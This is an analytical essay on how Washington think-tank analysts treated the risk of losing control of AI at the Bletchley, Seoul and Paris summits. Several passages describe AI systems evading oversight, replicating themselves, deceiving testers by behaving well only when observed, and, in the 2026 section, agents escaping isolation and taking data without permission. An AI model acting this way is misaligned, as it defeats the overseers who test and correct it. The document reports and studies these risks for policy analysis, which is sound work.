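# How CSIS and CSET analysts read the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

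## The three summits, the two research centers and the question put to them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss what to do about advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second, partly online and partly in Seoul, on 21–22 May 2024, and France held the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The first summit was about the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, and its agenda included the danger that people might lose control of such systems. By the third, the hosts were talking mainly about investment and getting AI into use.

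Analysts at two research centers in Washington, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), commented on the summits as they took place. Both centers work on national security and write for policymakers, so their commentary gives some idea of whether people in Washington saw the fear of losing control over AI as a problem for governments to work on, a phrase diplomats exchanged, a distraction from more important business, or not worth mentioning.

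### What the governments signed

The Bletchley Park summit was deliberately small. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Participants backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Several countries and the leading developers agreed on state-led testing of new models before release. The UK also presented its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Participants left some bolder ideas for later meetings, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Neither appeared in the texts that governments signed at Seoul or Paris.

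Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They wrote that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse of frontier models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". (Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what people meant it to pursue.) They gave no example of an issue of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies country by country. The blunter phrase "loss of control" comes from the chair's summary, in which British officials recorded that participants found it "particularly pressing", along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. The UK issued that summary on its own authority as chair, whereas China and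 the United States had agreed to the declaration's softer wording.

Seoul's signatories are harder to count because the summit produced three texts, and commentators' totals depend on which one they mean. Leaders met by video on 21 May, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. Ministers met in person the next day and issued a longer statement on behalf of 27 countries and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects all three texts. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, gives Seoul "only 11" signatories, which is the leaders' list. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives the ministers' figure of 27 nations.

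The leaders wrote of safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that belong together, but did not mention control or human oversight. The ministers recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which covers both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Their examples were getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". Autonomous replication is a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. An analyst who worked only from the leaders' declaration would have missed the most concrete description of this danger in any text that governments signed at the three summits.

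The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris meeting. China, which had signed at Bletchley, sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but were missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Separately, sixteen companies voluntarily promised, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish how they would manage severe risks. The leaders' annex was a first step toward a network of safety institutes.

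The Paris summit was much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries according to Caroli's commentary for CSIS. The commentary gives a cap of 100 individuals for Bletchley Park, though the British count of attendees was higher. Caroli also reports French announcements of more than €109 billion in investment. The final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, deals with access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. Its practical results were a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on the job market. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", broadly the spread of false or manipulated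 content. They wrote nothing about control, human oversight or the thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Canadian list has 60 entries, while Caroli counts 61.

| Text | Signatories | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | none |
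| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "evade human oversight", with examples |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | none |

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) similarly describes models departing from the limits set for them until a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Both conditions must hold. A program that behaves unexpectedly but stops when an engineer shuts it down has malfunctioned but is still under human control.

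Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for attacks, weapons or deception. The Seoul ministers gave examples of both misuse and loss of control. Their example of misuse was a model that helps a group without state backing make a chemical or biological weapon. Their example of loss of control was a model that copies itself and adapts without permission. If its operators then cannot find and delete the copies, they have lost control, even if no one intended any harm. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, made the same distinction in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* after the Paris summit, separating evidence of misuse "right now" from "systems that we don't understand well enough to control."

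Misuse and loss of control call for partly different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen customers and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the police can pursue someone who gets past both safeguards. These measures don't help much if the trouble starts with the model. In that case, it is more useful to test whether a system deceives its examiners, monitor it while it works, and have a way to shut it down that it cannot get around. Testing before release and safety institutes help against both dangers, so an analyst who recommends more testing, or praises a summit for its work on "AI safety", has not yet shown any interest in loss of control in particular. The phrase "AI safety" was broad enough at these meetings to cover biological weapons, biased algorithms and machines that resist shutdown.

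In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank instead uses the term "rogue AI" for advanced systems that operate "beyond human anticipation or intended oversight". This description is a little wider than the definition above, since it includes decisions that developers merely failed to foresee, but Frank gives losing control over frontier AI as a prominent example.

### CSIS and CSET

CSIS has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962 and calls itself bipartisan. CSIS's *Financial Information* lists individuals, foundations, corporations and governments as its sources of money. Its summit commentaries come from the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now the Wadhwani AI Center. CSIS (2023) announced the center in April 2023, seven months before Bletchley Park, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee.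 The center's task was to explain fast-moving technologies and their effects on US national security. Its founding director, Gregory C. Allen, had come to CSIS from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The center still emphasizes national security, and CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center*, a page on its current work, includes among its subjects how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can "responsibly accelerate AI adoption".

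All three summit hosts give money to CSIS. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists South Korea in the top band of donors, at $250,000 and up, the United Kingdom between $50,000 and $99,999, and France between $5,000 and $49,999. *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists the Wadhwani Foundation in the top band, and *Corporations* lists Amazon there, along with arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. CSIS revises its donor lists every year, so these may not match the years of the summits. *Ethics & Accountability* states that CSIS does not lobby or represent outside interests. CSIS does hire scholars to develop policy prescriptions. The donations are a reason to read praise of a host with some care, though Caroli's account of Paris is hardly flattering to the French government, which counts a little against the suspicion that donations led to favorable treatment.

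CSET is younger than CSIS and has a narrower brief. It opened in early 2019 at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service to give policymakers analysis of emerging technologies and their implications for security. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has also paid for a good deal of research on catastrophic risks from AI. When it announced a further $42 million from Open Philanthropy, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists smaller donors, including Google.org, the Musk Foundation, Microsoft and a safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The same page contains the rule "We do not advocate for policies", but allows publications to include researchers' own assessments of what would promote security. From the funding alone, one might expect CSET staff to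 write more about loss of control than their counterparts at CSIS, but this is only a guess about incentives and has to be checked against what they wrote.

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley Park, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not include CSIS or CSET, though it includes three other American research organizations (the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the RAND Corporation) and Open Philanthropy. An outside analyst could draw on the declaration, the chair's summary and the notes on the first day's discussions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

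The CSIS texts have four authors. Frank, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani center, wrote about Bletchley Park in two parts. The first covers how the summit framed the risks, and the second, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, covers where AI safety governance might go next. Allen and Georgia Adamson, a research associate, wrote about the Seoul summit in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Caroli, a senior fellow, wrote about Paris. CSET's main first-hand account of Paris comes from Shea-Blymyer, who attended the summit and several of the side events on risk.

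The biography on CSIS's event page *South Korea's AI Ambitions* (2025) credits Allen with an important role in shaping the US and allied policy agenda, including at the AI Safety Summit series. This involvement gives Allen some reason to want the summits to succeed, which may bear on Allen and Adamson's judgment that Seoul kept up the momentum of Bletchley Park. The group has since broken up. CSIS now describes Frank, Adamson and Caroli as former staff of the center, and CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* identifies Aalok Mehta as the center's director. The group's summit pieces show what particular people at the center thought at the time.

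### Telling the readings apart

To treat loss of control as a serious agenda item, an analyst has to name the risk, judge what the summit did about it, and draw some consequence for policy. An invented sentence that would pass is "Ministers recognized that models might evade oversight but set no threshold, and they should agree on one before they meet again." Naming the risk is not enough, since any summary of the agenda would do that. The consequence can be as modest as a call for better tests, provided the analyst connects it to systems that escape correction.

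The second reading treats the risk as a diplomatic concession. The analyst explains its presence, absence or wording by what hosts and guests needed from each other. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment provides a clear example from outside the two centers. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published in July 2024, before the Paris summit, he wrote that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control "in order to elevate its own vision" of AI governance (Pouget, 2024). He explains France's choice by its interests as host, not by the size of the danger. A writer can hold this view and still think the danger is grave, so one text may give evidence for two readings.

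A sentence counts toward the third reading, distraction, only if the analyst claims in it that the focus on loss of control took attention away from something more important. The neglected matter might be rivalry with China or harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. A paragraph about Chinese competition does not qualify without that claim, even in an article about a safety summit. A report of someone else's complaint qualifies only if the analyst agrees with it. This last condition matters for Frank, who discusses critics of the Bletchley agenda at length.

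The remaining possibility is that an analyst didn't mention loss of control, and how much a reader can infer from that depends on the summit. The Seoul ministers had described evasion of human oversight in plain terms, so an analyst who wrote about Seoul and didn't mention it left out something the ministers had written. The Paris signatories had written nothing on the subject, so an analyst had to introduce it. A mention of loss of control therefore carries more weight in a piece on Paris than in one on Bletchley Park, where the hosts had put it on the program. Even for Seoul, an omission is weak evidence of what an analyst believed. The analyst may have thought the risk unimportant or too familiar to repeat, or may have run out of space.

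There are few texts, and they vary in format between commentary, newsletter and interview. Frank organized an essay by categories of risk, so loss of control was almost certain to get a heading. Allen and Adamson, and later Caroli, used a question-and-answer format and set their own questions, so their choice of questions suggests what they found important. Shea-Blymyer was interviewed by Tom Nagorski, an editor, and The Cipher Brief edited the conversation for length and clarity. Loss of control came up after Nagorski asked what people were not worried enough about, so Shea-Blymyer was prompted to name a worry but chose which one.

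## CSIS on Bletchley Park: loss of control as one of four risks

In Part 1 of CSIS's two-part debrief on Bletchley Park, published in November 2023, Michael Frank called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance and praised the British government for choosing a precise scope, the safety of frontier AI. Frank also wrote that the summit and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk on its second day had brought long-term risks to the front of the AI safety debate. Loss of control was the most prominent of those risks, but Frank wrote less about it than about any other risk on the agenda.

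### Four risks and the space Frank gave them

Frank sorted the discussion into misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through society. These match the UK government's four roundtables on risk, in the same order. British officials had therefore chosen the categories, so we can infer little about Frank's own priorities from his listing loss of control as one of four. Before the summit, the government had said in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would concentrate on two areas, misuse and loss of control.

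Frank renamed one of the British categories, changing "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI" to "'Rogue AI' and Superalignment". Superalignment was OpenAI's word for the problem of keeping AI systems that are much smarter than people in line with what people want. The new heading shifts the emphasis from people losing control to a machine misbehaving, though the quotation marks around "Rogue AI" keep the idea at some distance.

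On misuse, Frank expected governments to agree fairly easily about biological weapons. Every country at the summit had joined the treaty that bans them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, had also required developers of models trained mainly on biological data to report to the government at a lower threshold of computing power. Researchers at the RAND Corporation were comparing the information a would-be weapon maker could get from language models with what was already on the internet. Frank was less hopeful about cyberattacks, where Washington's worries about China went beyond anything the delegates had discussed.

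Frank discussed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more able than the best human minds in almost every field, as part of the risk from unexpected capabilities. Some experts thought it might arrive in the 2020s, while others thought language models could never reach it. Frank found the delegates "relatively sanguine" about managing this uncertainty through testing and closer public scrutiny. The UK government's notes on that roundtable record more concern. Participants thought it very likely that AI would continue to surprise people, and they warned that sharing evaluation tools "does not mean we are risk-free".

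Frank presented "rogue AI" as a "theoretical risk" that was still being debated. The concern was that as models became better at reasoning, making decisions and acting in the physical world, they might develop goals that conflicted with their instructions. The only source Frank named was a July 2023 blog post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote that nobody knew how to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. They doubted that the usual safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would keep working. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. It stops being reliable once the raters can't tell whether an answer is good. Leike and Sutskever were still optimistic about new research, and Frank reported that they aimed to have technical solutions by 2027.

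The section on diffusion covers bias, lost jobs, concentrated economic power and disinformation, but most of it is about civil-society critics who thought the summit had chosen the wrong risks. The space given to these critics accounts for much of the difference in length in the table, which compares Frank's text with the British notes on the same four roundtables.

| Risk | Words in Frank's Part 1 | Words in the British notes |
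|---|---|---|
| Misuse | about 357 | about 182 |
| Unexpected capabilities | about 306 | about 229 |
| "Rogue AI" / loss of control | about 247 | about 293 |
| Diffusion / integration into society | about 481 | about 209 |

Loss of control is the longest of the four entries in the British notes and the shortest in Frank's commentary. Word counts are a crude measure, and the boundaries between the categories are loose. Counting the paragraph on superintelligence would bring Frank's entry on loss of control to about 350 words, roughly level with misuse. The two entries differ more in content than in length. On misuse, Frank could cite a treaty, a reporting rule and an experiment, whereas the passage on rogue AI cites only a blog post and some remarks from delegates.

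Frank opened the section on diffusion by writing that the summit's own readout acknowledged that rogue AI "may not necessarily materialize", while the diffusion of AI through the economy and society "is inevitable". The comparison is slightly uneven, because diffusion is a process and rogue AI is a harm. Frank was certain that people would use AI widely, but most of the harms in that section are things that AI "could" do, such as displace workers or centralize wealth. Loss of control also has a process behind it, the development of more capable and more independent models, which the delegates expected to continue. Comparing the two processes, or the two harms, would have narrowed the gap in certainty but not closed it, since people were already complaining of biased algorithms in 2023 and nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped human control. But governments also prepare for unlikely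 events when the damage would be great enough, and Frank did not weigh how bad either outcome would be.

### What the roundtable on loss of control concluded

On rogue AI, Frank reported that the delegates had resolved to list the "decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". They regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as no existential risk to humanity, even though "AI doomsayers" had been prominent in public debate that year.

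Frank's quotations here are accurate but selective. Apart from "AI doomsayers", which is his own phrase, they match the UK government's notes on a single roundtable, chaired on 1 November by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. British officials discussed the points with the chairs before publishing them, so the notes are a record of themes rather than a text the participants signed.

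| Points in the British notes on the roundtable | Treatment in Frank's debrief |
|---|---|
| Current systems are "relatively easily controlled" | Quoted |
| The reasons: they need human prompting, usually fail at planning over time and can do little in the real world | Dropped |
| Future models are "likely to improve on these dimensions", with significant consequences | Kept in a weaker form, as part of a general debate |
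| Future systems might consider actions that their developers would not expect or intend | Kept, in the definition of "rogue AI" |
| Current models "do not present an existential risk" | Quoted |
| It is unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that substantially evade human control | Kept, in the comparison with diffusion |
| The evidence is insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI | Dropped |
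| Governments might restrict, or even pause, some frontier development | Dropped |
| People should keep some decisions out of the hands of AI | Quoted, as something delegates "resolved" to define |
| Developers should test models rigorously in secure settings, and researchers should study how loss of control could come about | Dropped |

Participants thought the systems of 2023 were easy to control because those systems had three particular weaknesses. With those reasons left out, "relatively easily controlled" reads like a general finding about AI. A reader who knew them could have checked each new generation of models for the same weaknesses and seen when the judgment was becoming less reliable.

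Frank began the passage with two sentences on what future models might do, in wording close to the British notes. But Frank wrote that models "may" improve, where the notes have "likely", and attributed the worry to an unspecified debate and only the reassurance to the delegates. A reader would conclude that outsiders had worried about rogue AI and the delegates had reassured them, when delegates at the same roundtable had expressed both the worry and the reassurance.

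Frank handled the existential risk in a similar way. In the notes, participants stated that current models pose no such risk and doubted whether anyone could ever build a system that evades control. In the next sentence, they added that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat from a future model, whether through misalignment, misuse or inadequate control. Frank reported their doubt that the danger would ever arise, writing that it "may not necessarily materialize", but left out that nobody could yet rule it out.

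The possible pause is the most consequential omission for policymakers. The participants were cautious but far from relaxed. They thought it "may be suitable" to take more substantive action in the near term, which might include restricting or pausing some kinds of development while safety research continued. They added that such measures would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. Frank also made one of the milder points sound firmer than it was. The notes contain the view that people should not hand some decisions to AI, but no resolution to list those decisions.

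Some of this is due to length, since Frank had to fit a two-day meeting into a short commentary. The second day's record also lends some support to Frank's picture of untroubled delegates. The UK government's notes on the ministers' roundtables of 2 November do not mention loss of control. Ministers talked about disinformation before elections, skills, public trust and the uses of AI in health and development. But on the same day, the British hosts listed loss of control among the "particularly pressing" harms in their chair's summary, and Frank did not mention this in either part.

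### Part 2: governance without loss of control

In Part 2 of the CSIS debrief, Frank turned to what governments should do next and dropped the risk, using neither "loss of control" nor "rogue AI". Frank summarized the Bletchley Declaration in five principles, including safety testing by developers and the identification of "safety risks of shared concern", but left out the declaration's reference to issues of control. Frank presented the British and American safety institutes as major results of the summit but did not connect them with this risk, although the UK government had named "the potential for loss of control" among the subjects its institute would explore.

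Frank observed that the United Kingdom had enjoyed "considerable license" to write an agenda that suited its national AI goals, and expected South Korea and France to have the same opportunity at the next summits. France later used that opportunity at Paris. Frank's remark comes close to treating a summit's choice of risks as diplomacy, because it explains the agenda by the host's interests. But Frank was writing about agendas in general, and did not suggest that the United Kingdom had included loss of control for that reason or that a later host might remove it.

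Frank ended with three questions that governments would try to answer in 2024, about the limits of technical fixes, the need for new laws, and the forces other than law that might make AI safer. None is explicitly about loss of control, but an answer could help with it indirectly.

The discussion of technical fixes comes closest to addressing loss of control. Frank wanted solutions built so deeply into a model that "no amount of adversarial prompting could enable unsafe output", and compared them to a phone that opens only for the right fingerprint. Adversarial prompting means tricking a model into breaking its rules, so such solutions protect against misuse by a malicious user. They would not stop a model that pursued its own goal when its user had asked for nothing improper. Frank also noted that most safety work relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Part 1, Frank had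 reported the fear that this method would fail as models overtook people. The question about technical limits was the obvious place to return to that fear, but Frank instead took up the case for giving social scientists an equal role in safety work.

In the same discussion, Frank wondered whether large language models might be a passing phase before AI that is easier to explain, and noted that people could interpret older systems, such as airplane autopilots, more readily than neural networks. More explainable AI could help with control, because engineers who can see how a model reaches its decisions have a better chance of noticing a goal that nobody intended. Frank was also hopeful about smaller, more specialized models, but described all of these as possible trends in technology and did not ask governments to fund or require them.

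On legislation, Frank reported that many British and American regulators thought their existing powers were enough. The main example was Gill Whitehead of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, who said the Online Safety Act already covered deepfakes, AI in internet search and recommendation algorithms. The powers she listed were large fines, liability for senior managers and the ability to disrupt a service. These powers apply to products the public uses and offer little help with an unreleased model that gets round its restrictions on a developer's own computers, where a company would probably first meet the problem.

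For the other forces, Frank borrowed a scheme from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which law, the design of the technology, markets and social norms regulate behavior. Frank had most confidence in markets and norms. Customers had abandoned offensive chatbots and taken to ChatGPT, partly because its answers were safer, and public anger at a health insurer that had used algorithms to cut off care would make other companies hesitate. Both mechanisms work only if somebody notices the harm and the company can still withdraw the product. Customers have no way to punish a system that answers politely while evading its developer's monitoring, and a damaged reputation does not help a company recover a model it can no longer stop.

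No recommendation in Part 2 is aimed at loss of control, and the few that might help with it are aimed at unsafe outputs. Frank's debrief is therefore not a serious treatment of the risk, which would have to draw some consequence for policy as well as describe the danger. Frank did accept that governments should discuss it. The question on legislation begins with the statement that there was "broad consensus", apart from a few outliers, that the summit's themes, which included loss of control, deserved their place on the agenda.

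### What Carnegie's president drew from the same summit

Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington foreign-policy institution, chaired a roundtable on international cooperation at Bletchley Park. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), published a week later, mentions loss of control in a single sentence. In it, Cuéllar reports that a private-sector delegate familiar with the most advanced work suggested that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might show "rogue behaviors that may be difficult for humans to control".

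That sentence matters more to Cuéllar's argument than the whole passage on rogue AI does to Frank's. It ends a paragraph about how fast AI was moving, in which Cuéllar wrote that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade and that the next models might use ten times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Cuéllar begins the following paragraph with "Given these risks" and calls the summit a major diplomatic achievement because it had produced testing before release, two safety institutes and a scientific panel. Cuéllar thus offered the danger as a reason why the results mattered, while Frank described the two in separate parts without connecting them.

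Cuéllar's longer-term unfinished tasks also included "tripwires" that would bring certain models under closer scrutiny and constraints, and research into how billions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) would interact. At the closing session, leaders had discussed how to define the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous. Tripwires would also be useful against misuse, and Cuéllar did not reserve them for systems that escape correction, so they are only partly a policy response to loss of control. Cuéllar did not mention the possible pause either.

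Readers have reason to discount some of Cuéllar's enthusiasm. Carnegie's staff had worked with the British government on the summit and had argued for the scientific panel and for testing before release, so Cuéllar was praising results that Carnegie had helped to bring about. Cuéllar also credited all 28 governments with the agreement on testing, whereas the UK government attributed it to "a number of countries" and the companies. None of this affects the delegate's forecast, which included dates that readers could later check and was more useful to policymakers than a judgment about the models of 2023.

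### The judgment of easy control in 2026

The forecast period has begun, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent got round a government website's access controls and took data without permission. The most serious episode was in July, when OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during a security test run with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September OpenAI halted training of its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",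 according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that training had restarted, with tighter security and no internet access for its most advanced models.

This shows that the three weaknesses behind the roundtable's judgment did not last, not that the roundtable was wrong about the systems of 2023. The agents of 2026 still started from a task that people had set, but they worked through obstacles without further prompting and acted on live systems belonging to other organizations. The participants had called such improvement likely, though Frank had changed "likely" to "may". They had also raised the idea of a pause, and OpenAI eventually imposed one on itself. The hope of a technical solution by 2027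 looks doubtful. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI could still stop its training runs and cut off internet access, so these incidents fall short of a full loss of control. But in October it added four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September, and until then nobody could correct the agents involved in those three.

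## CSET around Bletchley Park: helping governments see what developers are building

Around the Bletchley Park summit, CSET focused mainly on an information gap. A few companies knew what the newest models could do, but governments knew too little to supervise them. CSET covered the summit itself in a short news item that linked to two longer texts, both based on meetings it had co-hosted in the summer of 2023. Both longer texts, but not the news item, mention loss of control, described as the danger that a model might copy itself and act without human help.

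### The newsletter of 16 November

The item appeared in policy.ai, CSET's AI policy newsletter, two weeks after the summit. The editors listed three results: governments had signed a declaration that "acknowledges the danger posed by 'frontier' AI models", a smaller group had agreed with the main developers to test new models before release, and Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science.

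The editors summarized the Bletchley Declaration in one line and did not explain what the danger was. The declaration names both misuse and "issues of control". The newsletter mentioned neither, so the omission does not suggest that the editors doubted loss of control in particular. They read another diplomatic text more closely in the same issue, comparing two versions of an American declaration on military AI. They pointed out that the new version lacked both a passage on human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons and a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Whether people should hand decisions to a weapon is, however, a different question from whether an AI system might escape correction.

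They also made the testing agreement sound firmer than it was by writing that governments and companies had "signed" it (they added that China had not taken part). The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement by the summit's chair, and it does not oblige any company to hand over a model. It records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can.

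### The roundtable with Google DeepMind

The newsletter linked to *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, a report on an online roundtable that CSET and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held in July 2023. Ten people attended, according to *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), whose chief AI scientist was among them. Three came from CSET, three from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. The others included Chris Painter of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous capabilities.

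The participants discussed five ways in which developers were extending language models: images and sound, access to outside tools, deeper reasoning and planning, longer memory, and more interaction between AI systems. Some worried most about tools, because a model that can use websites and software can take many actions with unpredictable results. A few months later, delegates at Bletchley Park judged current models easy to control because those models needed prompting, planned badly and could do little in the real world, but the CSET report had already described developers' work on planning and on the ability to act.

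Companies had begun to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and CSET's list of these capabilities covers both misuse and loss of control. Knowledge of how to make chemical or biological weapons mainly helps a malicious user. Autonomous replication, deception of human observers and "situational awareness", meaning a model's understanding of its own testing and deployment, matter more for control. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. CSET had written about autonomous replication and deception by the time of the Bletchley Park summit, before ministers at Seoul named both in May 2024.

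CSET acknowledged that the evidence was thin. Google DeepMind's summary of its roundtables, *Opportunities & Risks*, quotes a passage in which CSET called the concerns "speculative", because researchers had seen the capabilities only "in primitive forms". CSET still saw a reason to prepare, since waiting for definite proof "would be irresponsible, given the potential severity of the harm". Michael Frank, at CSIS, had also treated loss of control as theoretical, but he left it out when he went on to write about governance.

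Participants had limited faith in the tests. A test usually checks for one danger and can miss others. Results can also overstate or understate the danger. A model that writes instructions for a chemical weapon may do no harm if governments strictly control the ingredients. A model with too short a memory to run a large email fraud might manage it once it can save files and use other software. CSET concluded that tests at best give early warning of some risks, and a bad result could then trigger compulsory reporting and further precautions.

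The most practical ideas are in CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”*. It suggests that policymakers and developers should consider crisis management plans for AI accidents, and that developers should have clear procedures for alerting the authorities and other developers when they find a worrying capability. Frank's hopes for markets and public opinion depended on a company still being able to withdraw its product. A crisis plan would be useful when the company can't, for example if a model had copied itself onto computers its developer did not run. The participants also wanted independent auditors and suggested reducing the liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly. PNNL compares this to a cybersecurity scheme in which companies can report a flaw without becoming liable for it, but adds that nobody yet knows how to patch an AI system in a similar way.

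These proposals are not CSET policy, since the report carries a disclaimer that its themes do not necessarily reflect the views of either host.

### Toner and Fist: reporting before licenses

The newsletter also linked to *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), a blog post published on 26 October, six days before the summit. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, wrote it with Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research center. They drew on workshops the two centers had run that summer with supporters and skeptics of regulation.

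Toner and Fist, who did not mention Bletchley Park, began with warnings from researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, that systems not far beyond those of 2023 could help attackers or "could even autonomously replicate and cause harm". Experts disagreed about when this might happen, and some doubted it would happen at all. Toner and Fist thought it would be "unwise" for governments to dismiss the concern, and asked what a government could reasonably require while the experts still disagreed.

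A rule about frontier AI has to define it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Fist, proposed covering every model above a certain level of risk. Toner and Fist preferred to cover models at or beyond the current cutting edge, where governments face the most uncertainty about what comes next. This has a drawback for addressing loss of control, because a model that can copy itself may drop out of the definition when a newer model overtakes it, even though it keeps that ability. Toner and Fist allowed for a "thicker" frontier that includes somewhat older systems, which would delay the problem.

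The simplest way to identify the most advanced AI models is to look at computing power. It is easy to measure, it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and a high threshold spares small companies. Toner and Fist doubted that this measure would be enough for long. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so customers who want to avoid attention split large sums into smaller ones. AI developers might find similarly creative ways to count their computing power and stay below a threshold.

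Toner and Fist explained why many possible rules were hard to put into law in 2023. Developers had no mature methods for managing the risks of frontier AI, and regulators had little expertise in it. Heavy burdens could also lead developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. Some or all of these difficulties applied to compulsory security practices, prescribed tests for dangerous capabilities, fixed safety conditions for release, and licenses to train a model. Toner and Fist did not argue against licenses separately, but their reasons apply especially to them. An official who grants a license has to decide in advance that a model will be safe enough, and there was no agreed set of tests to base that decision on.

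Reporting is much less demanding for everyone, because a developer can tell a regulator how much computing power it used before anyone has settled what makes a model safe. Toner and Fist took up a proposal from a Carnegie Endowment commentary for a registry of large models. Developers would have to register a model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it, just as corporations register with the states where they want to do business. For both planned and completed systems, they would report the computing power, key facts about the training data and design, test results, and safety and security practices. The regulator would decide what to publish, since full disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Officials would learn about the technology by running the registry, which could become the "seed crystal" of a stronger regulator.

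Developers would first report the tests they already ran, and regulators would gradually make these tests compulsory. To stop companies from "grading their own homework", governments would build their own expertise and encourage independent auditors. Of the remaining measures, Toner and Fist thought protecting models from theft was the closest to ready, because standards already existed for other kinds of software.

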